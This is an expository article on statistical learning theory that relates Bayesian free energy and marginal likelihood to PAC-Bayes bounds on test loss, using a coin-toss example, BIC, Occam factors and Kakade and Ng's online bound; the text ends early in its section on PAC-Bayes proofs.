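# Free energy and PAC-Bayes: bounding test loss by the evidence per sample

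## Test loss, evidence and free energy: the quantities involved

In Bayesian statistics, the free energy of a model is the negative logarithm of its marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigned to a set of data before the data were observed. Statisticians use it to compare models, because of two models for the same data, the one with the lower free energy assigned those data the higher probability. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, a branch of learning theory that began in the late 1990s, addresses a different problem: how large a learned predictor's error can be on data that were not used to train it. The two subjects share a formula, in which the free energy divided by the number of observations, plus a correction, is an upper limit on the expected loss of a Bayesian posterior on new data.

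### Training loss and test loss

Suppose a source produces observations independently of one another, all from the same unknown distribution, and a learner has n of them. The learner also has a model, meaning a family of predictors, one for each setting θ of some parameters. For a coin, θ can be the probability of heads. For a neural network it is the full list of weights. A loss function ℓ(θ, x) scores how badly the predictor with parameters θ does on the observation x. Averaging it in two ways gives two quantities:

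Training loss: L_n(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, x_i), the average over the n observations in hand.

Test loss: L(θ) = E ℓ(θ, x), the expected loss on a new observation from the same source.

The learner wants a small test loss but can compute only the training loss, because the test loss depends on the unknown distribution, as Alquier explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021). For a θ fixed in advance, the training loss may be too high or too low on any one sample, but it averages to exactly L(θ) over repeated samples. The training loss is less reliable when the learner picks θ after looking at the data, because a search for the lowest training loss tends to find settings that fit the accidents of that particular sample. Holding back a test set avoids this problem but leaves less data to learn from. A generalisation bound instead gives an upper limit on the test loss using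 the training data alone.

The loss that connects all this to Bayesian statistics is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

ℓ(θ, x) = −ln p(x | θ).

A predictor that gave the outcome probability 1 has a loss of zero. Probability 1/2 costs ln 2, or 0.69, and probability 1/100 costs 4.61. The unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats make one bit. Log loss has no upper limit, since the probability can be as close to zero as one likes, and this will cause technical difficulties for anyone who wants to prove a bound. (For continuous outcomes a probability density takes the place of the probability, and the loss can then also be negative.)

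A coin is enough to show every quantity at work. Ten tosses give seven heads and three tails, in some particular order. A predictor with bias θ gives that sequence the probability θ⁷(1−θ)³, so its total training loss is

n·L_n(θ) = −7 ln θ − 3 ln(1−θ).

The training loss on the ten tosses is smallest at θ = 0.7, where it totals 6.11 nats, or 0.611 per toss. Suppose the coin is fair. The test loss of θ = 0.7 is then 0.780 per toss, which is higher than both its training loss and the 0.693 that θ = 0.5 would achieve.

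### Prior, posterior and evidence

A Bayesian does not pick a single θ. The starting point is a prior π, a probability distribution over parameter settings, fixed before the data arrive. The data enter through the likelihood, the probability that a given θ assigns to the whole sample. Because the observations are independent, the likelihood is a product of n probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. With log loss, therefore,

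p(data | θ) = exp(−n·L_n(θ)).

Training loss and likelihood are the same information on two scales. Bayes' theorem then turns the prior into the posterior, which will carry the symbol ρ_n:

ρ_n(θ) = π(θ) · exp(−n·L_n(θ)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ π(θ) · exp(−n·L_n(θ)) dθ.

The denominator Z_n is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the entire data set averaged over the prior. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two levels of inference. At the first level, the statistician assumes one model and infers its parameters. Z_n is then only the constant that normalizes the posterior, and people commonly ignore it. At the second level, the statistician compares models, and if they all have equal prior probability, the evidence alone determines their ranking.

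The free energy is F_n = −ln Z_n. The name comes from statistical physics, where minus the logarithm of a similar sum over states gives the free energy of a system, up to a factor for temperature. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) uses the term "Bayes free energy" for this quantity. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) restrict the integral to one neighbourhood of parameter settings and call the resulting quantity a local free energy.

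For the coin, let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The evidence is

Z = ∫ θ⁷(1−θ)³ dθ = 7!·3!/11! = 1/1320,

and the free energy is ln 1320 = 7.19 nats. Compare a second model, on which the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn. It has no free parameter, so its evidence is just the probability of the sequence, (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, and its free energy is 6.93 nats. The fair-coin model wins, although the first model contains a setting, θ = 0.7, that would have scored 6.11. The margin is slim. Starting from equal odds, the data favour the fair coin by 1320 to 1024, or about 1.3 to 1.

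A model that contains a better-fitting predictor can still have lower evidence. MacKay's explanation is that each model's probabilities must sum to one over all the data sets that might have occurred, and a flexible model spreads that probability more widely. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1024 ways, and the fair-coin model gives each sequence the same probability. The uniform-prior model gives probability 1/11 to the sequence of ten heads and the same to ten tails, which leaves less for the many mixed sequences. Seven heads is mixed enough for the fair-coin model to have higher evidence. Eight heads would have reversed the result, since the uniform-prior model gives each such sequence probability 1/495. More data at the same rate would also have reversed it. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the free energy is 63.3 nats for the uniform-prior model and 69.3 for the fair-coin model.

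### The free energy as a minimum

The evidence is an average over the prior, which makes it hard to see what it has to do with the loss of the posterior. A short calculation supplies the link. It needs one more definition, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of a distribution ρ from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ ln( ρ(θ)/π(θ) ),

where E_ρ stands for the average over settings θ drawn from ρ. If π is uniform over some range and ρ is uniform over a tenth of that range, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It is infinite if ρ puts any probability where π has none. It is never negative, which follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1: applied to t = π/ρ, this gives −KL(ρ‖π) ≤ E_ρ(π/ρ) − 1 ≤ 0. Equality holds only when the two distributions agree.

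Now take any distribution ρ over the parameters, whether or not it came from Bayes' theorem, and measure its divergence from the Bayesian posterior ρ_n. Putting in the formula for ρ_n splits the logarithm into three parts:

KL(ρ‖ρ_n) = E_ρ ln(ρ/π) + n·E_ρ L_n + ln Z_n = KL(ρ‖π) + n·E_ρ L_n − F_n.

Moving F_n to the other side gives

n·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π) = F_n + KL(ρ‖ρ_n).

The last term is zero when ρ is the Bayesian posterior and positive otherwise. So the left-hand side can never fall below F_n, and it reaches F_n at the posterior and nowhere else:

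F_n = min over ρ of { n·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π) }.

This is the variational identity, which is decades older than PAC-Bayes theory. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan in 1976. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988. Many authors write it as a maximum, with the signs reversed. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) uses the form with a minimum, which suits losses better, and includes the same calculation.

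In words, the identity describes a trade. A distribution ρ can lower its average training loss by concentrating on settings that fit the data, but concentrating takes it further from the prior and raises the KL term. For the coin one can try out some candidates (figures in nats, each rounded separately):

| Distribution ρ over the bias | Total training loss, n·E_ρ L_n | KL(ρ‖π) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
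| The prior itself | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Uniform between 0.5 and 0.9 | 6.47 | 0.92 | 7.38 |
| Uniform between 0.6 and 0.8 | 6.19 | 1.61 | 7.80 |
| All probability at 0.7 | 6.11 | infinite | infinite |
| The Bayesian posterior | 6.55 | 0.64 | 7.19 |

The uniform-prior model's free energy of 7.19 nats has two parts. The posterior's training loss accounts for 6.55 nats, a little more than the 6.11 of the best single bias, because the posterior keeps some probability on biases that fit less well. The other 0.64 nats are the posterior's divergence from the prior. Shrinking a uniform distribution to about 53% of its width gives the same divergence, so the ten tosses have not narrowed down the bias very much.

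Dividing by n gives the form that matters for generalisation:

F_n/n = E_{ρ_n} L_n + KL(ρ_n‖π)/n.

The free energy per sample is the average training loss of the posterior plus the KL divergence per sample. For the coin this is 0.655 + 0.064 = 0.719 nats per toss. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* deals with models flexible enough to fit the training data exactly. If the posterior contains only parameter settings that do so, the training loss is zero and the free energy equals the KL divergence.

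Suppose a penalty D(ρ, π) does not depend on the loss and, for every loss function, the expected loss under ρ plus D(ρ, π) is at least the free energy, with equality when ρ is the posterior for that loss. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) shows that D must then be the KL divergence. For any ρ, the total loss can be chosen as −ln(ρ/π), which makes ρ the posterior and the evidence 1, so the free energy is zero. The expected loss under ρ is −KL(ρ‖π), so equality requires D(ρ, π) = KL(ρ‖π). Other penalties can be useful for other purposes, but they break the exact link with the evidence.

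Z_n usually cannot be computed for a neural network, so the statistician restricts ρ to a convenient family such as Gaussians and minimizes the sum in the identity over that family. The minimum is an upper bound on the free energy, and exceeds it by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_n), where ρ is the minimizer. This method is called variational inference, and the negative of the sum is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

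The second variation multiplies the training loss by a weight β, called the inverse temperature. The same algebra shows that the minimiser of βn·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π) is the Gibbs posterior, the distribution proportional to π·exp(−βn·L_n). With log loss and β = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Increasing β makes it follow the data more closely, while decreasing β keeps it nearer the prior. The algebra doesn't require log loss, so a Gibbs posterior also exists for squared error or error counts, though exp(−n·L_n) is then not the likelihood of a model.

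### From the evidence to the test loss

Everything so far concerns the training data. The identity is exact and holds for any data, but it doesn't bound the loss on new observations. PAC-Bayes theory gives upper bounds on E_ρ L, the test loss averaged over ρ, that hold for every ρ at once with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the data. Many of these bounds contain the same two quantities, training loss and KL divergence from the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that the same posterior minimises both the free-energy objective and an upper bound on the test loss. In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) used the evidence to bound the test loss. Under log loss, and provided very large losses are rare enough, the posterior's average test loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most F_n/n plus ln(1/δ)/n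 plus a term for how much the loss varies.

The coin example shows why the additions are necessary. If the coin is fair, a bias drawn from the posterior has an average test loss of 0.807 nats per toss, but the free energy per sample is only 0.719 nats. Seven heads in ten tosses is an unremarkable result for a fair coin, so this shortfall doesn't come from unusual data.

The average in that calculation is the Gibbs loss, which is the average loss from predicting with a single θ drawn from the posterior. Bayesians more often average the predictions first and then score the result, which gives the predictive loss. The posterior for the coin has a mean of 2/3, so the averaged prediction is heads with probability 2/3, and its loss against a fair coin is 0.752, lower than the Gibbs loss of 0.807. The predictive loss can never exceed the Gibbs loss, because −ln is convex and so, by Jensen's inequality,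 the loss of an average of probabilities is at most the average of their losses. Any upper bound on the Gibbs loss is therefore also an upper bound on the predictive loss, though it may be loose.

### From log loss to error rate

In classification, people usually want to know how often a predictor is wrong, and nats are an unfamiliar way to put it. The conversion is simple, and *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) contains a clean proof. Suppose that a classifier gives a probability to each class and calls the class with the highest one. If the call is wrong, some other class had at least as much probability as the true one. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true class had at most 1/2, and the log loss on that example was at least ln 2. On a correct call the log loss is at least zero. Averaging over new examples gives

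error rate ≤ log loss / ln 2,

for any number of classes. A test log loss of 0.10 nats means that at most 14% of calls are wrong.

The step also works for posteriors because it holds for each θ separately. The average error rate of classifiers drawn from the posterior is therefore at most the Gibbs loss divided by ln 2. The error rate of the averaged prediction has the same bound, because its log loss is no higher than the Gibbs loss. This is a small advantage of using log loss. A bound derived directly on the error rate of random draws must be doubled to cover their majority vote, as Germain and colleagues recall, and in some cases the vote's error rate is about twice that of the draws.

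The limit can be loose. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and gives the true class a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.2 whenever it is wrong. Its log loss is 0.18 nats, which guarantees an error rate below about 26%, though the actual rate is 5%. Once the log loss reaches 0.693 nats, the limit is 100% or more and rules out nothing. This threshold is the same for any number of classes. With a thousand classes, uniform guessing has a log loss of 6.9 nats, so a classifier has to learn a great deal before the limit becomes informative. A low error rate does not limit the log loss in return, because a classifier that rarely errs can still have a very large log loss if it was nearly certain on the few occasions when it was wrong.

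For the coin, the bound on the error rate derived from log loss is very loose, even when the coin's bias is known exactly. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time has a log loss of 0.611 per toss, which guarantees only that their error rate is at most 88%. If they call heads every time, they are wrong on 30% of tosses.

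## 1978–2004: what makes the free energy large

On the ten coin tosses, the best single bias has a total training loss of 6.11 nats, but the free energy of the uniform-prior model is 7.19. The difference of 1.08 nats comes from not knowing the bias in advance. Between 1978 and 2004, statisticians and learning theorists worked out that this difference grows with the number of parameters and with the distance between the settings that predict well and the region where the prior puts most of its probability.

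### Schwarz's penalty on parameters

A statistician who fits polynomials to data has to choose their degree. Maximum likelihood doesn't help, because a higher degree never fits the data worse. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, asked which of several such models a Bayesian would find most probable given many observations. The answer comes from Laplace's method, which approximates the evidence integral using the area around the integrand's peak.

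Let θ̂ be the setting with the lowest training loss. The slope of L_n is zero there, so close to θ̂ the loss is roughly quadratic:

n·L_n(θ) ≈ n·L_n(θ̂) + (n/2)·(θ−θ̂)ᵀH(θ−θ̂),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_n at θ̂. As n grows, the likelihood exp(−n·L_n) shrinks to a narrow peak. The prior density hardly varies across this peak, so the constant π(θ̂) can replace it. What remains is a Gaussian integral over d parameters, equal to (2π/n)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2), in which 2π is the number 6.28 and has nothing to do with the prior. Taking minus the logarithm gives the Laplace approximation:

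F_n ≈ n·L_n(θ̂) + (d/2)·ln n + [ ½ ln det H − (d/2) ln 2π − ln π(θ̂) ].

The terms in the bracket do not grow with n. Without them, the formula is

F_n ≈ n·L_n(θ̂) + (d/2)·ln n.

Statisticians call twice the right-hand side the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. The logarithm arises because n observations usually determine a parameter to within a distance proportional to 1/√n, so the share of the prior that still fits the data shrinks like n^(−1/2) for one parameter and n^(−d/2) for d parameters. Minus the logarithm of that share gives the (d/2) ln n term.

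For the ten tosses, the Laplace approximation gives 7.12 nats, and the exact value is 7.19. For 100 tosses with 70 heads, it is within 0.01 nats of the exact value. Schwarz's shorter formula gives 7.26 nats for the ten tosses and 63.39 for the 100, which are too high by 0.07 and 0.13.

Schwarz proved that the error of the short formula stays bounded as n grows, for linear models within the exponential families, which include the Gaussian and binomial distributions. He bounded the log-likelihood near its peak between two quadratics, whose exponentials are easy to integrate, and showed that the rest of the parameter space contributes a vanishing share of the integral. If the prior's density is bounded and does not drop to zero near the peak, the prior affects only the bounded error. Schwarz therefore recommended the criterion to non-Bayesians too.

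The short formula's error can be large even though it is bounded. Making a uniform prior a thousand times wider in each parameter raises the free energy by ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, per parameter. The short formula omits this increase, which the term ½ ln n matches only at a million observations.

Hirotugu Akaike had proposed a different penalty a few years earlier, equal to one nat per parameter in these units. Schwarz's penalty of ½ ln n per parameter is larger with eight or more observations and reaches 3.45 nats at a thousand, so it favours smaller models. Schwarz concluded that Akaike's criterion could not be asymptotically optimal under his paper's Bayesian assumptions. This conclusion concerns finding the most probable model and doesn't show which criterion leads to better predictions.

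The derivation requires H to be invertible. In many neural networks, the loss stays flat along some directions in parameter space, and the coefficient of ln n can then be smaller than d/2.

### The Occam factor

Fourteen years later, MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), gave the same approximation a more intuitive form. With one parameter and a uniform prior, the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, so

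evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width).

MacKay calls the ratio of widths the Occam factor, a term he takes from the physicist Stephen Gull. The term refers to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. For several parameters, the factor is a ratio of volumes, which one can compute from the Hessian.

The Occam factor is the evidence divided by the likelihood of the best bias, and for the ten tosses it is 0.34. MacKay suggests thinking of a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, of which only one remains after the data arrive. On this reading, the uniform prior contained about three distinguishable coins. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the factor is 0.11, or about nine distinguishable coins, because more data reveal smaller differences in bias.

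The penalty for a parameter grows slowly with n, while the penalty for a bad fit grows in proportion to n. After ten tosses, the fair-coin model fits worse than the best bias by 0.82 nats, which is less than the 1.08 nats that the free parameter adds. After 100 tosses at the same rate of heads, it fits worse by 8.2 nats, and the parameter adds only 2.2. This is why the comparison favored the fair coin after ten tosses and the model with a free parameter after 100. MacKay saw the same asymmetry when he plotted the evidence for polynomials of increasing degree. The evidence rose steeply while the polynomials were too simple for the data, then fell gently.

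When two models both fit the data perfectly, the Occam factor alone can decide between them. In the 2003 chapter MacKay asks what rule produced the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a constant. Another is that each number x is followed by cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. Both theories contain a rule that reproduces the data with zero training loss. If the first number and the constant can each be any integer from −50 to 50, the first theory has evidence 1/101², or a free energy of 9.2 nats. For the cubic, MacKay lets each numerator range from −50 to 50 and each denominator from 1 to 50, which gives a free energy of 26.7 nats. The odds are about forty million to one in favour of adding a constant. The exact odds depend on the ranges chosen. If a range is infinite, the prior no longer sums to one and the comparison has no meaning, so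 MacKay insists on proper priors for comparing models.

MacKay's experiments in 1992 showed that adding parameters does not always increase the free energy. He fitted several families of curves to 37 noisy data points. With polynomials, the evidence peaked and then declined as he added terms. With radial basis functions, which are identical bumps spaced evenly along the axis, it levelled off after the first forty or fifty bumps. Packing bumps of a fixed width more densely doesn't let the model produce any substantially new curve, so it doesn't spread its probability more thinly over possible data sets.

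MacKay also worked out how many parameters the data determine. For each direction in parameter space, let h be the curvature of the total training loss and α the curvature of minus the log prior. The direction counts as h/(h+α) of a parameter. This fraction is close to one if the data determine the parameter and close to zero if the prior does. Adding up the fractions gives an effective number of parameters, which can be far below d.

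A second data set came from a known curve, a Hermite function with three coefficients. The Hermite model had a log evidence of 42.2 and the best of the other families had 27.1, so the true family was more than a million times as probable as any other. MacKay proves that if the data come from one model's own prior and likelihood, the expected free energy of any other fixed model is higher by the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over data sets. This expectation averages over parameters drawn from the prior, so if the actual parameters are untypical of the prior, a false model can have the lower free energy until there are more data.

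Not all Bayesians conclude that small models are better. In a 2011 exchange on his blog, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, the statistician Andrew Gelman told MacKay that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he has. He added that bigger models need "bigger prior distributions", which he had only recently begun to think about seriously. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because a large model with a well-chosen prior can have a low free energy. The bumps that add nothing to the free energy are a small example.

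### Free energy as the length of a message

The free energy also determines how far a model can compress the data. If a sender and a receiver agree on a probability distribution over messages, the ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. For a whole data set, p is the evidence, so transmitting the data using the model takes F_n/ln 2 bits, apart from rounding. The ten tosses take 10.4 bits under the uniform-prior model and exactly 10 under the fair-coin model.

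Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed in 1968 choosing the model that gives the shortest message. In the simplest scheme, the sender first transmits the fitted parameters and then the data, encoded with those parameters. Stating each parameter with more digits lengthens the first part, but using too few lengthens the second, because the rounded parameters fit the data worse. The best precision is close to the width of the posterior, so the length of the first part in nats is about minus the logarithm of the Occam factor. A thousand observations fix a parameter about ten times as precisely as ten do, so stating it takes about ln 10, or 2.3, more nats.

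The two-part message is slightly too long, because the sender commits to one parameter setting when many neighbouring ones would have done. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp found a way round this in 1993, which MacKay explains in the 2003 chapter. Suppose the sender also has some unrelated bits to transmit, and uses them to pick θ at random from the posterior. Encoding θ under the prior costs −ln π(θ), and encoding the data given θ costs n·L_n(θ). Once the receiver has decoded the data, they can compute the posterior for themselves and work out which bits picked θ. This returns −ln ρ_n(θ) nats of the unrelated message for free. The net cost is

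−ln π(θ) + n·L_n(θ) + ln ρ_n(θ) = −ln Z_n = F_n,

whichever θ the sender happened to pick. Averaged over the posterior, the first and third terms make up KL(ρ_n‖π). The KL divergence in the variational identity is therefore the net cost of describing the parameters.

MacKay saw no practical advantage in message lengths over computing the evidence directly. But thinking in terms of message lengths leads to another scheme, in which the sender transmits no parameters. The sender and receiver both start from the prior and update it after each observation. The message length for each new observation is then the log loss of predicting it from the earlier ones.

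### A sum of predictions

The scheme works because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first element, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In terms of free energy,

F_n = Σ −ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), summed from i = 1 to n,

where each p is the averaged prediction of the posterior based on the first i−1 observations. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) proves this by telescoping and refers to a 1984 article by the statistician Philip Dawid. Each prediction is the ratio Z_i/Z_{i−1}, and in the product of these ratios everything cancels except Z_n.

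With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in m tosses is (h+1)/(m+2). If the seven heads came first, their predicted probabilities were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and their log losses add up to 2.08 nats. The three tails that followed had lower predicted probabilities, 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11, and their losses add up to 5.11 nats. The free energy is the total, 7.19 nats. Another order of the same tosses would give different individual losses with the same sum.

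Every observation in this sum is new to the model at the moment of prediction. The free energy is thus a record of performance on unseen data, even though computing it takes no test set. If the observations are independent and come from one source, the expected log loss on observation i is the expected test loss after i−1 observations. Write G_m for the expected test loss of the averaged prediction after m observations. Taking expectations over data sets gives

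E F_n / n = (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_{n−1}) / n.

The expected free energy per sample is the average of the expected test loss over all smaller sample sizes, including zero. If the expected test loss falls with every observation, then its value after n observations, G_n, is below every term in that average, so the expected free energy per sample is an upper bound on G_n. This follows from the rules of probability and the independence of the observations, without PAC-Bayes theory. The model need not contain the true distribution.

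When the loss falls steadily, the bound can be quite loose, because the average includes predictions made from very little data. In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky (2020) compare the average loss with the loss on the next observation for regular models, assuming that the true parameters are drawn from the prior. With d parameters and n observations, the total excess loss, relative to a predictor that knows the parameters, grows like (d/2) ln n. The excess on the next observation is about d/(2n), the rate at which this total grows. With ten parameters and a thousand observations, the average excess is roughly 0.035 nats, counting only the ln n term, and the excess on the next observation is about 0.005 nats.

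Comparing the evidence with leave-one-out cross-validation also shows the difference. Cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others, so, as MacKay points out, it estimates only the last term of the sum, averaged over random orderings, while the evidence adds up all the terms. For the ten tosses, cross-validation gives 0.706 nats per toss and the evidence 0.719. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) stress that the evidence still counts the early losses of a model that starts badly but learns quickly.

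### When more data make predictions worse

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the test loss falls. Xu and Raginsky show that the expected loss never rises with more data if the data come from the model and its prior. This is because Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible expected loss under these conditions, and a predictor could always ignore an additional observation. But the expected loss is an average over parameter values drawn from the prior, so the loss can still rise for a particular source.

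A fair coin is such a source. Before the first toss, the uniform-prior model predicts heads with probability 1/2, which is exactly right, so its expected loss is 0.693 nats. After the first toss, the model gives probability 2/3 to whichever side came up, and its expected loss rises to 0.752. The loss reaches 0.765 after two tosses and then declines. The expected free energy per toss starts at 0.693 and is below the current expected loss for samples of up to six tosses, so it bounds the loss only from the seventh toss on. At ten tosses, the expected free energy is 0.745 nats per toss and the expected loss is 0.732.

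These are averages over samples. On a single sample the predictive loss can still exceed the free energy per toss, as it did with seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin.

We can avoid the assumption by averaging the predictions of all n successive posteriors, from the prior up to the posterior based on n−1 observations, instead of predicting from the final one. By Jensen's inequality, the expected test loss of this average is at most E F_n/n, whether or not learning improves at every step. Learning theorists call this an online-to-batch conversion. In *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) describe it as a standard method with a long history, but warn against relying on it for more than bounds in expectation. They cite a result of Jean-Yves Audibert for squared loss, in which the averaged predictor has an expected excess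 loss of order 1/n, but the excess is of order 1/√n with non-negligible probability. The expectation can stay small because the averaged predictor can do better than the best single candidate on some data sets, and these negative excess losses offset the large positive ones. They address this by changing the loss on which the learner updates.

The loss of the ordinary posterior at a fixed sample size is harder to bound. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) notes that convergence of the average loss is weaker than convergence of the loss itself. A method could predict badly at a few scattered sample sizes and still have a good average. *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors* (Grünwald and Kotłowski, 2011) poses the open problem of turning the easy bounds on cumulative loss into bounds on the loss at a given n. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) still lists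 the loss on a single test example as a challenge when the data may be arbitrary.

### Kakade and Ng's bound: distance and complexity

Schwarz's formula describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no guarantee at any particular n, and it leaves the prior's effect in the remainder. In *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms* (2004), Kakade and Ng proved an upper bound on the free energy that holds at every n and includes the prior's effect explicitly. The bound holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen to make the Bayesian predict badly.

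They consider models that predict an outcome y from a vector of inputs x through the weighted sum θ·x, where θ has d components. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is one such model, and logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, is another. The theorem has three conditions:

- The prior is a Gaussian N(0, σ²I), centred on zero with variance σ² in every direction.
- No input vector is longer than 1.
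- The loss, as a function of θ·x, has a second derivative of at most c in absolute value.

Then, for every comparison parameter θ*,

F_n ≤ n·L_n(θ*) + ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·ln(1 + ncσ²/d).

The proof starts from the variational identity, by which F_n is at most n·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π) for any distribution ρ. Putting all the probability on θ* would make the KL divergence infinite, so Kakade and Ng spread it over a small Gaussian N(θ*, ε²I) and leave the width ε open. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

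KL(ρ‖π) = ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( ε²/σ² − 1 − ln(ε²/σ²) ).

Spreading out also costs some fit. When θ varies around θ* with variance ε² in each direction, the sum θ·x has mean θ*·x and a variance of at most ε², because x is no longer than 1. In a Taylor expansion of the loss around θ*·x, the first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term is at most cε²/2. Over n observations, therefore,

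n·E_ρ L_n ≤ n·L_n(θ*) + ncε²/2.

Setting the derivative of the total with respect to ε² to zero gives the best compromise between fit and divergence:

ε² = dσ²/(d + ncσ²).

At this width the terms ncε²/2 and dε²/(2σ²) add up to d/2, which cancels the −d/2 in the KL divergence. This leaves −(d/2) ln(ε²/σ²), which equals (d/2) ln(1 + ncσ²/d).

The theorem separates two reasons for a large free energy. The distance term, ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²), measures how far the good parameters lie from the centre of the prior, and it does not grow with n. The complexity term, (d/2) ln(1 + ncσ²/d), measures how much the data narrow the parameters down. It is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor (ε/σ)^d, the ratio of the small Gaussian's width to the prior's width, multiplied over all d directions. For large n it grows as (d/2) ln n, as in Schwarz's formula.

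With ten parameters, a thousand observations and σ² = c = 1, the best width ε is about 0.1, a tenth of the prior's. The complexity term is 5·ln 101, or 23.1 nats, which is 0.023 nats per sample. If ‖θ*‖² is 10, which is typical of parameters drawn from the prior, the distance term is 5 nats, or 0.005 per sample, and the free energy per sample exceeds the training loss of θ* by at most 0.028 nats. If ‖θ*‖² is 1000, for instance because every component is ten prior standard deviations from zero, the distance term is 500 nats, or 0.5 per sample. That is large for a yes-or-no prediction, where giving each answer probability 1/2 yields a loss of only 0.693 nats.

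A wider prior helps when the good parameters are far away (excess over the training loss of θ*, in nats per sample):

| Prior variance σ² | Complexity term | Total if ‖θ*‖² = 10 | Total if ‖θ*‖² = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.523 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.051 |

Raising the variance a hundredfold doubles the complexity term but removes nearly all of the 0.5 from the distance term. This asymmetry is typical, because the complexity term grows only logarithmically with the width of the prior, while the distance term falls with the square of the width. More data also reduce both terms. With 100,000 observations and the original prior, the distance term is 0.005 nats per sample and the complexity term is below 0.001.

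Kakade and Ng show that for Gaussian linear regression, essentially no method can do better in the worst case. For any prediction method, there is a sequence of data on which its cumulative loss has the same distance term and nearly the same complexity term. They also give results for predicting with the single most probable θ instead of averaging over the posterior. For logistic regression with a prior standard deviation of at most 0.5, their guarantee then has four times the loss of θ* on the right-hand side. For squared loss, they construct a sequence on which the single-setting method falls behind by an amount proportional to n. Most of the benefit in the theorem therefore comes from averaging.

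For typical data the complexity term can be smaller. Kakade, Seeger and Foster, in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, replace it with a quantity that depends on the observed inputs, and for Gaussian regression their bound is an equality. With prior variance 1, the new term is ½·Σ ln(1 + c·h_j), where h_j measures how much the inputs extend in the j-th direction. If the inputs in the example have ten components but vary in only three directions, the term is at most 8.7 nats instead of 23.1. They also give a smaller curvature for logistic regression, c = 1/4, which by itself lowers the 23.1 nats to 16.3. In models with infinitely many directions, an unlucky set of inputs can make the term grow in proportion to n, so that the term per sample does not approach zero.

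As it stands, the theorem is about the free energy and contains no test loss. The chain rule supplies the connection. Suppose the observations are independent, and fix θ* before seeing them, so that its training loss averages to its test loss L(θ*). The averaged predictor from the online-to-batch conversion then has an expected test loss of at most

L(θ*) + (1/n)·[ ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·ln(1 + ncσ²/d) ].

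In the example with the nearby parameters, the learner's loss is within 0.028 nats of the best θ* can do. This guarantee holds on average over the data sets the source might have produced, and it compares the learner with a test loss that nobody can observe. To get a limit that a learner can compute from one data set, and that holds with high probability for the posterior itself, we need a PAC-Bayes bound.

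## 1997–2007: PAC-Bayes bounds and their proof

Bayesian prediction is optimal when the data come from the model and its prior, but in practice nobody can check whether they do. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, recalls experiments by Michael Kearns and colleagues in which Bayesian and shortest-message methods tended to overfit when the Bayesian assumptions failed.

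In PAC learning, which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984, learning theorists require a guarantee to hold with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, whatever distribution the sample comes from. PAC-Bayes theory keeps this requirement but lets the learner use a prior to favour some rules over others. If the prior is wrong, the bound on the test loss becomes loose but still holds.

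### The prior as a budget

Suppose the loss is 1 when a rule misclassifies an example and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test loss of one rule θ, fixed in advance, exceeds its training loss on n examples by more than s with probability at most exp(−2ns²). With a million rules, some are likely to do better on the sample than on new data, and the probabilities of being misled by each rule add up.

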